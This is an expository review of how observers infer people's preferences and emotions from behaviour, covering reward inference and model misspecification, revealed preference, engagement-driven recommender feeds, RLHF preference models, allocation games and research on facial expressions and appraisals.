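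However, in many cases, an observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength still did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. This also held when the observer assumed the wrong form of short-sightedness. Shah told Filan that he had come to see Boltzmann rationality as a reasonable default, but that an observer who assumes it will probably infer the wrong rewards when people keep making the same mistake, because the observer will take the mistake for something they want.

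### How small errors grow

No model of people is perfect, so it matters whether a nearly correct model gives nearly correct rewards. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) found that small errors in the model can lead to either small or large errors in the inferred rewards. They measured the model's error by how far its probabilities for each action were from the true ones.

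Hong and colleagues first proved that, when actions vary continuously, an arbitrarily small error in the model of a person can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. The proof constructs a person who differs from the model only at the exact actions in the data. For example, a driver might be unusually likely to turn the wheel by 12.3 degrees but not by 12.2 or 12.4. They think this is unlikely in practice.

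Their more hopeful result assumes that the probability of an action, as a function of the reward, has a single clear peak. A number c measures how sharp the peak is. Averaged over possible data sets:

squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the model

A better model then guarantees a smaller upper bound on the error in the inferred reward, but the bound can still be large. For a Boltzmann-rational choice between two options with β = 1, 2/c is about 10 if the options differ in value by at most 1, and about 44 if they differ by up to 3. When a preference is strong, the person almost always makes the same choice, so very different strengths of preference lead to nearly the same behaviour.

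Hong and colleagues report that small errors in the model didn't cause large errors in the reward in simulations or in a computer game with human players. They also give a simple navigation example in which their assumption fails.

Skalse and Abate object that this assumption is opaque and that the analysis requires a single best-fitting reward function, which rarely exists. They also criticise Hong and colleagues' measure of distance between reward functions. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for going to the gym are close together by that measure but favour opposite actions, while the original and shaped rewards in the corridor were far apart but led to identical behaviour.

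Skalse and Abate used a different measure of distance and found that the standard models tolerate some kinds of error, but that even a mild error in the discount factor or the transition function can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. Suppose someone with a discount factor of 0.95 is indifferent between a reward of 10 now and another reward 20 steps later. The later reward must be worth about 28. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.99 would infer that it is worth only about 12, and would wrongly expect the person to prefer a reward of 20 to it if both were available now.

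This doesn't contradict the hopeful result, because Hong and colleagues measure a model's error by the behaviour it predicts. An observer who knew that the later reward was worth 28 and assumed a discount factor of 0.99 would predict that the person clearly prefers to wait, when in fact the person is indifferent. A small error in the discount factor is therefore a large error by their measure.

People's mistakes can also change as they gain experience. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who watches someone still learning to act well. They assume either that the learner's average shortfall from the best fixed policy shrinks towards zero or that the learner gradually becomes Boltzmann-rational. In each case, they prove guarantees for some inference algorithms or show that no guarantee is possible. Their approach replaces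 the assumption that the person is already competent with an assumption about how the person improves.

### Charity

Philosophers faced a version of this problem decades before computer scientists did. In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), Donald Davidson considered someone trying to understand a speaker of an unknown language. If the speaker looks at the rain and utters a sentence, the sentence may mean that it's raining, or it may mean that the sun is shining and the speaker is mistaken. The interpreter needs to know what the speaker believes to work out what the words mean, and vice versa. Davidson's answer was a principle of charity, by which the interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly right and mostly consistent.

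David Lewis published a paper with the same title in 1974 and extended the question to desires. He asked what a man called Karl believes, wants and means, given all the physical facts about him. Lewis proposed several principles for answering this. One is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Another, which Lewis called charity, is that Karl should believe and desire roughly what someone with his life history ought to.

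Davidson's interpreter has to work out a speaker's beliefs and meanings together, much as Armstrong and Mindermann's observer has to work out a person's planner and reward together. The solutions are similar too, since both rely on charitable assumptions. For the observer, these are assumptions about how well people pursue what they want, such as Boltzmann rationality or Shah and colleagues' choice to initialize the planner near optimal.

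But it isn't enough to be charitable about people's reasoning. Under the greedy pair, the gym member makes no mistakes, since she gets the maximum reward every time. An observer who tried to attribute as few mistakes as possible would therefore prefer it to the pair in which she gives in to temptation. To reject the greedy pair, the observer also has to assume something about what she wants, such as that people want things like health and company, and not just to do whatever they happen to do. Lewis's principle of charity covers this, but it relies on the observer's view of what is worth wanting.

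### Whether there is a fact to find

It is unclear whether charity helps an observer discover what a person wants or helps create the answer. Christiano thinks progress in cognitive science is more likely to show that the question isn't well defined than to answer it. Davidson accepted that more than one interpretation could be correct, but he compared the differences to those between Fahrenheit and Celsius. This comparison suits harmless ambiguities, such as doubling every reward, but not a choice between helping someone get fit and keeping them at home. Lewis was more confident, and held that if the known principles allowed two very different perfect interpretations of Karl, this would only prove we hadn't yet found all the principles.

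Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and that these judgements often agree. People can't derive these judgements from behaviour alone, so they must share assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations. If researchers could identify these assumptions, they could build them into a machine.

The same paper also gives evidence that people don't share all of these assumptions. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of survey questions can also affect what people say about their values.

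Shared assumptions are probably enough to rule out the degenerate pairs and the opposite reward. Few people would think the student wanted to miss the deadline. Shared assumptions are less likely to settle cases where both explanations are familiar, such as whether someone who keeps buying donuts really prefers the café. If there is a fact about what the person wants, people may all be wrong about it even when they agree.

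Another example from Armstrong and Mindermann suggests that there sometimes is such a fact. Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob has been betting confidently. She stays in the game. She may want the money and have worked out from her cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his manner that his hand is better. These explanations lead to the same action from exactly opposite rewards, but they involve different calculations. An observer who could see whether she was working from her cards or from Bob's behaviour could tell them apart. With a real brain, the observer would first have to work out which activity represents the cards and which represents Bob, and that requires interpretation too.

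## Preferences inferred from choices, clicks and comparisons

Economists have long inferred people's preferences from their choices. In *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* (1938), Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of demand on what people buy, with no assumptions about the satisfaction they get from it. Economists later called this approach revealed preference. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, her choice reveals that she prefers the first.

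Inferring preferences from choices requires the choices to be consistent. Suppose coffee costs £2 and tea costs £1, and a shopper spends £10 on three coffees and four teas. Two coffees and five teas would have cost £9, so she has revealed a preference for the first basket. The next week, coffee costs £1 and tea costs £2. If she now spends £12 on two coffees and five teas, she contradicts herself, because the first basket would have cost only £11. Under Samuelson's condition, which economists call the weak axiom of revealed preference, someone who chooses X when Y is available must never choose Y when X is available.

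Amartya Sen argued in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) that people often choose by social rules and not only by preference. For example, two prisoners might both stay silent because they think it's wrong to betray a partner, even though each would get a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does. An observer who inferred preferences from their choices would conclude that each cares about the other's sentence, but each may care only about their own and follow the rule anyway.

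Sen's best-known example comes from *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993). A dinner guest wants the last apple in the fruit bowl but takes nothing, because taking it would be rude. If the bowl had held two apples, she would have taken one. This violates the weak axiom, since she chooses taking nothing over taking an apple in the first case and the reverse in the second. But her choices make sense to anyone who knows about table manners.

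Defenders of revealed preference reply that the theory only has to fit people's choices into a consistent pattern. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008) that preferences in economics summarise what people choose and don't describe what goes on in their heads or what makes them happy. Defenders can also argue that the guest's choices are consistent because taking the last apple and taking an apple that leaves one for somebody else are different options.

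This works for the apple, but an observer who can always describe the options more finely can make any behaviour consistent, much as the greedy pair made the gym member's habits optimal. The observer already needs to know something about what the guest cares about to decide which differences between options matter. Accepting the reply also means giving up on inferring motives, which many observers want to do. A host can predict whether the guest will take the last apple without knowing her motives, but needs to know them to decide whether to buy more apples.

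### Two selves, one stream of clicks

Recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts or videos to show people online, can wrongly infer what people want from how much they consume. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare them to a party host whose guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away.

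Their model divides a user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, who share control of one session on a platform. The user sees one post after another. If a post appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next post without deciding to. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app in the first place, and can foresee how the impulsive self will behave. Four numbers determine what happens:

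- v is the average benefit of a post while the reflective self is still interested;
- w is the benefit the user could have had by doing something else in that time;
- q is the probability, after each post, that the reflective self still wants more;
- p is the probability that a post hooks the impulsive self.

The averages for a user who visits the platform are:

posts per visit = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

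net benefit per visit = (v − w) / (1 − q) − pw / (1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the posts that the reflective self wants. The second covers the posts that the user sees after having had enough. Each of these brings no benefit and subtracts w. If the net benefit would be negative, the reflective self stays away.

Suppose v = 3, w = 1 and q = 0.8, and the platform tries out posts that are more and more likely to hook the impulsive self:

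| Probability p that a post hooks the user | Posts per visit | Net benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

The platform in the model is designed to make users happy, but it treats longer sessions as a sign of happiness. Engagement nearly triples while the user gets almost nothing out of the extra time, and then the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues note that people who announce that they are deleting their accounts are often among the most engaged.

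Better posts can also lengthen a session by holding the reflective self's interest for longer, and the platform can't tell from session lengths which of the two causes is responsible. Take one feed with q = 0.75 and p = 0.5, and another with q = 0.5 and p = 0.75. Swapping p and q doesn't change the distribution of session lengths, so users see an average of five posts per visit on both feeds. But with the same v and w as before, the net benefit is 7 on the first feed and 1 on the second. The preference therefore can't be identified from this data, even though it is closely connected to the click.

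Avoiding every post that appeals to impulse would also be a mistake, because such posts can be worth more to the reflective self too. Suppose v rises steadily with p, from 3 at p = 0 towards 3.8 at p = 1. The net benefit then peaks at 11 when p = 0.5. A platform that maximised engagement would raise p to about 0.93, where users see about 19 posts per visit and are close to quitting.

The model treats the reflective self's preferences as what the user actually wants. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that this is a choice of perspective, and that one could instead say a person has two inconsistent sets of preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann think every observer needs a normative assumption of this kind. Most people would probably accept this assumption for the last handful of chips. It is less obvious for someone who enjoys an evening of silly videos but later says they should have read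 a book.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms could learn more by adding even small amounts of other data, for example by asking users. Milli, Carroll and colleagues surveyed Twitter (now X) users for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025). Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted how likely a user was to reply to a tweet, share it or linger on it.

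The researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users over about two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each person, keeping them hidden during collection. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. For political tweets, they also judged how partisan the tweet was and whether it expressed hostility towards the other side.

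This table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings vary):

| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The political tweets the algorithm chose were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, by 0.24 standard deviations each, and left readers feeling worse about their political opponents. Readers felt more of all four emotions the study measured, including happiness. The researchers had expected the algorithm to make readers happier and less angry, since contented users should come back more often.

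Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement ranking than with the chronological one, so users prefer the engagement ranking by the standard of revealed preference. When asked, they preferred the tweets it chose only very slightly overall, and liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological timeline. This fits the two-selves model for political tweets, but it doesn't show that the algorithm serves users badly in general. The study also measured tweets at one point in time, so it can't show whether anyone regretted a whole session or got less out of Twitter over a year.

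Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline for each person, using the ten tweets out of roughly 20 that the person said they most wanted to see. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but almost all of the fall in partisanship came from showing fewer tweets by the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. So what people say they want isn't necessarily gentler or fairer than what they click on, and dislike of political opponents may be partly a considered preference. There may also have been few civil tweets from opponents to choose from, since each person had only about 20 tweets and half of those were picked for engagement.

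The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and rating 20 tweets in a row isn't much like scrolling. Their answers are also behaviour and have their own weaknesses. But the answers can show whether someone engaged with a tweet because they wanted more like it or for another reason, such as anger, which clicks alone can't. If someone replies furiously to a tweet and then says they don't want to see more like it, the observer has a reason not to count the reply as a request for more.

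In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues annotated the basic human values expressed in the feeds of 715 American users of X and studied how these values related to the algorithm's ranking. They describe engagement as at best an indirect proxy for the values that users say they hold.

### Comparing outcomes or decisions

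Developers of language models also ask people what they prefer, usually by showing them two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developers use many of these choices to train a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

The usual formula for these choices is the Bradley-Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952:

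P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two options. This is the Boltzmann rule for two options with β = 1, so the choice probabilities depend only on the difference between the rewards. For example, if people pick A 88% of the time, its reward is 2 higher than B's. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the observed choices most probable.

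People can also compare stretches of behaviour, such as two short clips of a robot. The formula then needs one number for each clip, and it isn't obvious what that number should be. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, point out that nearly all recent work adds up the rewards within the clip. They propose using regret, which measures how much worse the agent's decisions were than the best ones available. When actions have certain outcomes, regret is:

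regret = best total from the start of the clip − (rewards in the clip + best total from its end)

Suppose a robot stands in a long corridor, and its task ends when it goes through a door at the far right. People compare a clip of the robot taking one step towards the door with a clip of it taking one step away. They pick the step towards the door 88% of the time, so the numbers for the two clips must differ by 2. Two observers could explain this differently:

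- If people judge outcomes, a step towards the door earns 2 more than a step away.
- If people judge decisions, every step can have the same reward of −1. A step away has a regret of 2, because it wastes that step and the step back, while a step towards the door has a regret of 0.

The choice of explanation matters when a machine acts on the rewards. The first observer knows only the difference between the two steps. Rewards of 0 for a step towards the door and −2 for a step away would fit, and would send the robot through the door. Rewards of 3 and 1 would fit equally well, but the robot would earn 4 every time it went forward and back, so it would pace the corridor forever instead of finishing the task. More comparisons between single steps wouldn't help, because adding the same amount to every step's reward doesn't change the difference in total reward between clips of equal length.

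Knox and colleagues prove that if people choose by regret, unlimited comparisons identify a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. If people choose by the rewards in each clip, even unlimited comparisons don't guarantee this in several settings, including tasks where the agent can take paths of different lengths.

In an example from Knox and colleagues, one clip ends with a car speeding towards a brick wall, and another shows a car escaping an almost certain crash with a scrape. Adding up the rewards in each clip favours the first, because it contains no penalty yet, though most people would presumably prefer the second. Knox and colleagues also collected real preferences in a simulated grid world. The regret model predicted these preferences better than summed rewards did, and it produced policies that served people's interests better.

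People may sometimes judge the outcome rather than the decision. Someone watching a friend buy a winning lottery ticket could approve of the result or disapprove of the purchase, and Knox and colleagues suspect that training or the wording of the question can influence which of the two people judge. The regret model also assumes that people can recognise a good decision. A person who barely knows chess can see who won but may not know which move was a mistake.

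The distinction between the two models largely disappears when people compare two complete answers to the same prompt. Both answers start from the same place and end the task, and Knox and colleagues show that the models then agree if each action has only one possible outcome. The distinction could matter again when people compare single turns of a longer conversation, or unfinished pieces of work. A clarifying question, for example, achieves nothing by itself but may be the best decision available.

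### Motives in allocation games

Choices can reveal much more when an experimenter designs the options. *Inferring Hidden Motives* uses a game in which one person chooses between two ways of paying themselves and a stranger, who can't respond. The paper models how much the chooser likes each option with a formula. In a simple version:

worth = s × own + a × other − e × max(other − own, 0) − g × max(own − other, 0)

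Here "own" and "other" are the two payments. The four weights represent self-interest (s), altruism (a), envy of someone who gets more (e) and guilt about getting more (g). The Boltzmann rule turns the worth of the two options into the probability of choosing each one, and the observer updates the probability of each set of weights after every choice.

Many experiments on generosity can't separate these motives. If a person dividing ten coins gives a stranger four instead of two, the stranger gets more and the gap between them shrinks, so altruism and guilt both explain the gift. Suppose instead that the person chooses between 3 coins each and 3 for themselves with 5 for the stranger. An altruist takes the second option, while someone who dislikes inequality takes the first. The experiment drew all four payments at random from 1 to 5, which allows 625 different games, including many with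 choices of this kind.

Even so, some motives can't be distinguished unless the formula treats them differently. If a person minded being ahead exactly as much as they enjoyed being behind, self-interest of 1 and altruism of 0.2 with a weight of 0.3 on the gap would lead to the same choices as self-interest of 0.7 and altruism of 0.5 with no weight on the gap. Splitting the gap into envy and guilt removes this particular ambiguity.

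In one experiment, 83 people watched four computer-controlled characters make choices, then predicted their later choices. The characters included one that was selfish and one that cared equally about both payments. Across roughly 13,000 predictions, the model assigned an average probability of about 65% to the prediction each person made. The best of more than 15,000 rival models, which sorted the characters into a few types, averaged about 53%. The other rivals that the paper names did worse than a model that always assigns 50%, so outperforming them means little. These figures measure how well the models matched people's predictions about the characters, not how accurate those predictions were.

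In the other experiment, 73 students took turns choosing and predicting one another's choices, giving about 120 responses each. The researchers compared 526 possible formulas and preferred one with seven parameters, which adds exponents to the four weights. On average, choosers had a self-interest weight of 0.68 and an altruism weight of 0.05, and a third of them put a negative weight on the stranger's payment. Guilt (0.26) was much stronger than envy (0.02), but the students' first predictions wrongly implied that envy (0.20) was stronger than guilt (−0.04).

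To test whether weights can be inferred from choices, the researchers simulated choosers with known weights. With 60 choices from each, the correlation between true and inferred weights was 0.86 for altruism, 0.83 for self-interest, 0.71 for envy and 0.60 for guilt. The correlations for two of the three exponents were below 0.4, and the average across all seven parameters was 0.63. In a simpler test with only self-interest and altruism, simulated observers' beliefs about altruism had a correlation of 0.89 with the true values after 24 choices, and a lower one when the choosers were erratic.

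This is good evidence that an observer can recover some social motives in considerable detail from choices alone. But the observer had advantages that observers usually lack. It knew both options and exactly what each was worth in coins. Payments varied independently, the same person chose many times, and the stranger couldn't retaliate or negotiate. The simulated choosers also followed the formula the observer used to interpret them, so the test couldn't reveal whether that formula was wrong.

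Real people may not follow this formula. When the researchers allowed a second formula, which measures payments as gains or losses around the midpoint of 3, 37 of the 73 students fitted it better. The first formula may therefore give misleading weights for about half the group. The students also knew that they might meet the same partner again. The researchers accept that this may have made many of them more cooperative, so some of the measured altruism could be strategic.

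The paper calls the weights values, but in the model they act directly on the choice. They measure how much a person will give up for a stranger, but not the reason. The passer-by who values the welfare of others and the one who wants God's approval could make the same choices in all 625 games, and the observer would give both the same altruism weight.

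## Emotions inferred from faces and situations

A face alone is weak evidence of any particular emotion, although it may seem to reveal what someone feels more directly than a choice reveals what they value. An emotion can cause a facial expression in one step, so how hard it is to infer must depend on more than the number of steps. Observers can also infer an emotion from the situation by considering what the person wanted and expected. This takes more steps, and it goes wrong if the observer misjudges either.

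### How often angry people scowl

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviews research on whether anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise can each be inferred from a particular facial expression. This depends partly on reliability (how often people who feel the emotion make the expected face) and specificity (how rarely people make that face without feeling the emotion).

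An example with invented numbers shows why both matter. Suppose 10% of the people in a meeting are angry, and an observer sees one of them scowl:

| Angry people who scowl | Other people who scowl | Probability that the scowling person is angry |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 25% |
| 80% | 10% | 47% |
| 30% | 1% | 77% |

Even if 80% of angry people scowled, a scowling person would probably not be angry, because so many people who aren't angry scowl too. In the last row, a scowl is good evidence of anger, but an observer who relied on it would miss 70% of angry people.

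In a typical experiment, researchers show people a photograph or film clip meant to evoke an emotion, ask them how they feel, and record how their faces move. Trained coders note each visible movement, such as a lowered brow, without interpreting it. Barrett and colleagues treat it as strong evidence that a face expresses an emotion if people make the expected movements 70% to 90% of the time they feel it, moderate evidence at 40% to 69%, and weak evidence at 20% to 39%.

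"Emotional Expressions Reconsidered" (2019) concludes that people make the expected faces, such as scowling when angry, more often than chance, but that expressions vary substantially between cultures, situations and individuals. Similar faces also accompany different emotions, and people often scowl for reasons other than anger, such as concentration or confusion.

In a 2021 meta-analysis, *Do Emotions Result in Their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, Durán and Fernández-Dols found that people who felt one of the six emotions showed its full predicted expression about 13% of the time on average, and at least part of it about 23% of the time. The average correlation between the strength of the feeling and the strength of the expression was 0.30. These figures measure reliability, so they don't show how much an observer can learn from an expression when it appears. Laboratory experiments may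 also evoke only mild feelings.

*Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* found that actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate reliability and specificity, although actors should produce clearer expressions because they want an audience to understand them. Researchers analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios, and one group of participants rated how strongly each scenario evoked 13 emotions. When other participants judged the emotions in the photographs, their answers depended on whether they also saw the scenario.

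Some companies nevertheless use faces to judge people. The Association for Psychological Science's *Emotion-Detection Applications Built on Outdated Science, Report Warns* (2019) mentions software that tracks job applicants' facial movements during interviews. Such software may detect a scowl correctly, but the scowl doesn't show whether the applicant is angry or thinking hard.

### Tennis players after an important point

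Strong emotion doesn't always make a face easier to read. In *Body Cues, Not Facial Expressions, Discriminate Between Intense Positive and Negative Emotions*, Aviezer, Trope and Todorov (2012) showed viewers photographs of professional tennis players who had just won or lost a high-stakes point. Viewers could tell winners from losers when they saw only the body, but not when they saw only the face.

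Viewers who saw both face and body could easily tell winners from losers, according to UNSW (2012), an Australian university. They also thought they could see the emotion in the face. To find out where this impression came from, the researchers put losers' faces on winners' bodies and vice versa. Princeton University's *Don't read my lips!* (2013) reports that judgements usually followed the body, so viewers called a winner's face negative when it was on a loser's body. People may therefore sincerely believe they read an emotion from a face that gave no information about it.

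FORRT's online atlas of replications lists two attempts to replicate *Body Cues, Not Facial Expressions*. In 2018, Camerer and colleagues again found a clear difference between people's ratings of winning and losing bodies. In *I react to bodies but not faces* (2026), Pillaud, Chassaing-Monjou and Cottin ran five experiments and only partly confirmed what they had set out to show, and the atlas records the outcome as mixed.

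The tennis study has a better check than most research on emotion, because the score shows who won the point independently of anyone's judgement. It doesn't record feelings, though, and a player who wins a point after a bad game may still be angry. The result also concerns moments of peak intensity, so it doesn't show that viewers would fail to recognise a contented smile over dinner. But viewers learned much more from the body than from the face, and how deeply an emotion is hidden can't explain that difference, because the body is no closer to the emotion than the face is.

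### The case for expressions as signals

Many researchers still think that facial expressions signal emotion. *From seeing to showing* traces this view to Charles Darwin and to the psychologist Paul Ekman, who used cross-cultural research to argue that people everywhere can recognise the expressions of six basic emotions.

According to Barrett and colleagues, supporters of this approach think that each emotion has a typical expression with some variation around it, and that other processes explain larger departures from it. For example, a furious employee may smile at a customer because scowling would be rude, or may deliberately hide the anger from a manager.

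This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test. If researchers can attribute any missing scowl to a hidden rule of politeness, no set of faces could count against the theory, just as no behaviour could count against a planner that fits every reward. To test the theory well, researchers would have to predict in advance when people will hide an emotion. The distinction also makes little difference to someone watching the employee, who sees a smile either way.

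*A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* argues that an emotion has an expression only if showing it to others brought our ancestors more benefit than cost. For example, a parent who shows fear or disgust can warn a child about danger. Envy and regret seem to have no unique facial expression, and pride and shame show in the body. On this view, an expression depends partly on who is watching, as speech does.

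Larger studies outside the laboratory offer some support for the idea that facial expressions vary regularly with situations. In *Sixteen Facial Expressions Occur in Similar Contexts Worldwide* (2021), Cowen, Keltner and colleagues used a neural network to classify expressions in six million videos from 144 countries. Each kind of expression was more common in particular contexts, and about 70% of this pattern was the same across 12 world regions. This is good evidence that expressions and situations are linked in similar ways around the world. But the researchers didn't know what the people in the videos felt, so the study isn't evidence that an observer could infer one person's emotion from one face.

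### Wants, expectations and feelings

Appraisal theorists explain emotions by how a person evaluates an event. They ask whether the person got what they wanted, how likely the outcome seemed, who caused it and whether the person could have changed it. Two people can therefore feel differently about the same event. A candidate who fails an exam she expected to pass may be shocked, while one who never wanted the qualification may be relieved.

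Houlihan and colleagues cite a study of 6,000 real events that tested how much such evaluations reveal about emotions. A simple classifier used people's ratings of 25 aspects of each event to predict which of 14 emotions they had reported. It was right 51% of the time, compared with about 7% for random guessing. The ratings therefore contain a lot of information about emotions, but even an observer who knew all 25 would often have been wrong.

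In *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference*, Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues (2019) propose that individual appraisals produce individual facial movements, and that observers infer these appraisals before they name an emotion. Wide eyes might then show that a person found an event unexpected, but not whether they are afraid or delighted. This could explain why observers can learn something about a person's emotion from their face but can rarely identify it from the face alone.

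### Predicting a player's feelings in three stages

Observers usually have to infer what a person wanted and expected, as well as how the person feels. Houlihan and colleagues built a model of how observers do this for "Split or Steal", the game show about sharing or taking a pot of money. The model works in three stages:

1. It uses inverse planning to infer the player's preferences and beliefs from the player's choice.
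2. It calculates how the player would appraise the outcome, given those preferences and beliefs.
3. It turns the appraisals into predictions of how strongly the player feels each of 20 emotions, such as guilt, envy and relief.

In the first stage, the model assumes that players may care about money, about not getting more than the other player and about not getting less. They may also care about their reputation, so the model computes what an observer would infer about their preferences from each choice. A player who cared only about money would have no reason to split, because stealing never pays less.

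A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the stages fit together. Suppose the pot is worth 10, and each player values an outcome as follows:

worth = money − 0.8 × amount ahead − 0.2 × amount behind

The first player trusts the opponent and thinks there is a 60% chance that the opponent will split. The second player is cynical and puts that chance at 20%, but gains 3 from looking generous on television. Both choose to split, and the opponent steals:

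| | Trusting player | Cynical player |
|---|---|---|
| Expected worth of splitting | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Expected worth of stealing | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Actual worth | −2 | 1 |
| Difference from expectation | −4.2 | −1.4 |

The difference from expectation is one kind of appraisal in the model. Others measure how good the outcome was in itself, how much better or worse it would have been if the opponent had chosen differently, and how much better or worse if the player had. The trusting player would have been 7 better off if the opponent had split, but only 2 better off by stealing. The full model calculates 19 appraisals. It covers a range of possible preferences and beliefs instead of assuming exact ones, and treats each extra dollar as worth less than the one before.

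The model learned which appraisals belong to which emotion from the predictions of 554 people; the researchers did not decide this in advance. These people watched two players negotiate and then judged how a player would feel after each of eight games. The model learned, for example, that observers expect more gratitude from a player who wins more than expected, and from one whose opponent could have taken the whole pot but chose not to.

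For the test, 1,512 other people predicted the emotions of 20 particular players. They saw a photograph and a short description of each one, such as a software engineer at Google or a city council member about to campaign for the state senate. Houlihan and colleagues compared the full model with two simpler ones. In one, the player's choice revealed nothing about the player's preferences or beliefs. The other considered only money. The scores measure agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect, and unlike an ordinary correlation they also penalise predictions that are consistently too high or too low:

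| Model | Predicted emotions | How predictions differed between individual players and a typical one |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| Nothing inferred from the choice | 0.76 | 0.09 |
| Money only | 0.66 | 0.12 |

The simpler models score fairly well in the first column because observers' predictions depend largely on the outcome. Almost everyone expects winners to be happier than losers. The second column better tests whether a model captures inferences about a particular mind, and the simpler models almost completely failed there. The full model scored only a moderate 0.44, though observers also disagreed about how the players would differ.

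Observers' predictions, even of joy, depended on players' preferences for things other than money. They expected a player who split and took half the pot to be about as joyful as one who stole and took all of it. They also expected more guilt from a player who stole, and more envy from a player who split and lost everything.

The main weakness of reasoning in stages is that early mistakes carry through to later steps. An observer who mistakes the cynical player for the trusting one will predict a disappointment three times as large as the real one, even if every later step is correct. In the experiment, a job title and a photograph were enough to change what observers thought a player cared about, and therefore what they thought the player felt. If the software engineer didn't fit the stereotype, the predicted envy would be wrong too.

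These scores again measure agreement with observers. Houlihan and colleagues note that people predict others' emotions accurately in some contexts but make systematic errors in others.

### From a reaction back to beliefs and wants

An observer can also reason in the opposite direction, from a player's reaction to whether the player was trusting or cynical. Both types made the same choice, so the choice did little to distinguish them, but their reactions might help. Suppose the observer thinks the two types are equally likely, and expects a trusting player to look shocked at the theft 60% of the time and a cynical one 20% of the time. If the player looks shocked, the probability that the player was trusting rises from 50% to 75%.

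The meaning of the reaction depends on the event. If the opponent had split, the cynical player would have been more surprised than the trusting player, because the outcome would have exceeded the cynical player's expectation by 5.6 and the trusting player's by 2.8. An astonished face would then suggest that the player had been cynical. An observer who saw the face but not the outcome couldn't tell which inference to draw.

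Someone who smiles at an outcome probably wanted it, and someone whose eyes open wide probably didn't expect it, to use examples from Houlihan and colleagues. Wu, Baker, Tenenbaum and Schulz (2018) studied such inferences in *Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions*. Their experiments varied whether a character wanted an outcome, expected it and caused it, and participants tried to infer her beliefs and desires from her reactions.

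In all the experiments, participants worked out what the character wanted. How well they inferred her beliefs depended on whether they saw her react only to the actual outcome or also to the outcome she had expected. They failed to infer her beliefs when she had caused the outcome by an action that made little sense given what she wanted and believed. A Bayesian model's predictions correlated with participants' judgements at 0.95 or higher.

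These results support the idea that emotions can reveal goals and beliefs that actions leave unclear. The desire behind an emotion can be easier to infer than the emotion itself, since an observer can sometimes tell that someone got what she wanted without knowing whether she feels joy, pride or relief. But the researchers chose both the characters' mental states and the matching expressions. The tennis photographs suggest that real faces may not always show even whether someone wanted an outcome.

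### What readers and authors call the same emotion

A direct way to check an inferred emotion is to ask the person. For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 729 social media posts from 123 Americans, who labelled their own posts with any of 27 emotions or as neutral. Each post then received labels from three people who shared the writer's age group, gender and race, three who differed from the writer in at least two of these, and five language models.

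Li and colleagues combined the labels in each group by majority vote and compared them with the author's. In the table, precision is the share of a group's labels that the author had also chosen, and recall is the share of the author's labels that the group found. The F1 score combines the two, and a perfect match would score 1. All three are averages across the emotions:

| Annotators | Precision | Recall | F1 |
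|---|---|---|---|
| People similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| People different from the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

All three groups did poorly. For at least half of the posts, the majority vote of people who differed from the author included none of the labels the author had chosen. People who shared the author's background did a little better, but telling the language models about that background made almost no practical difference.

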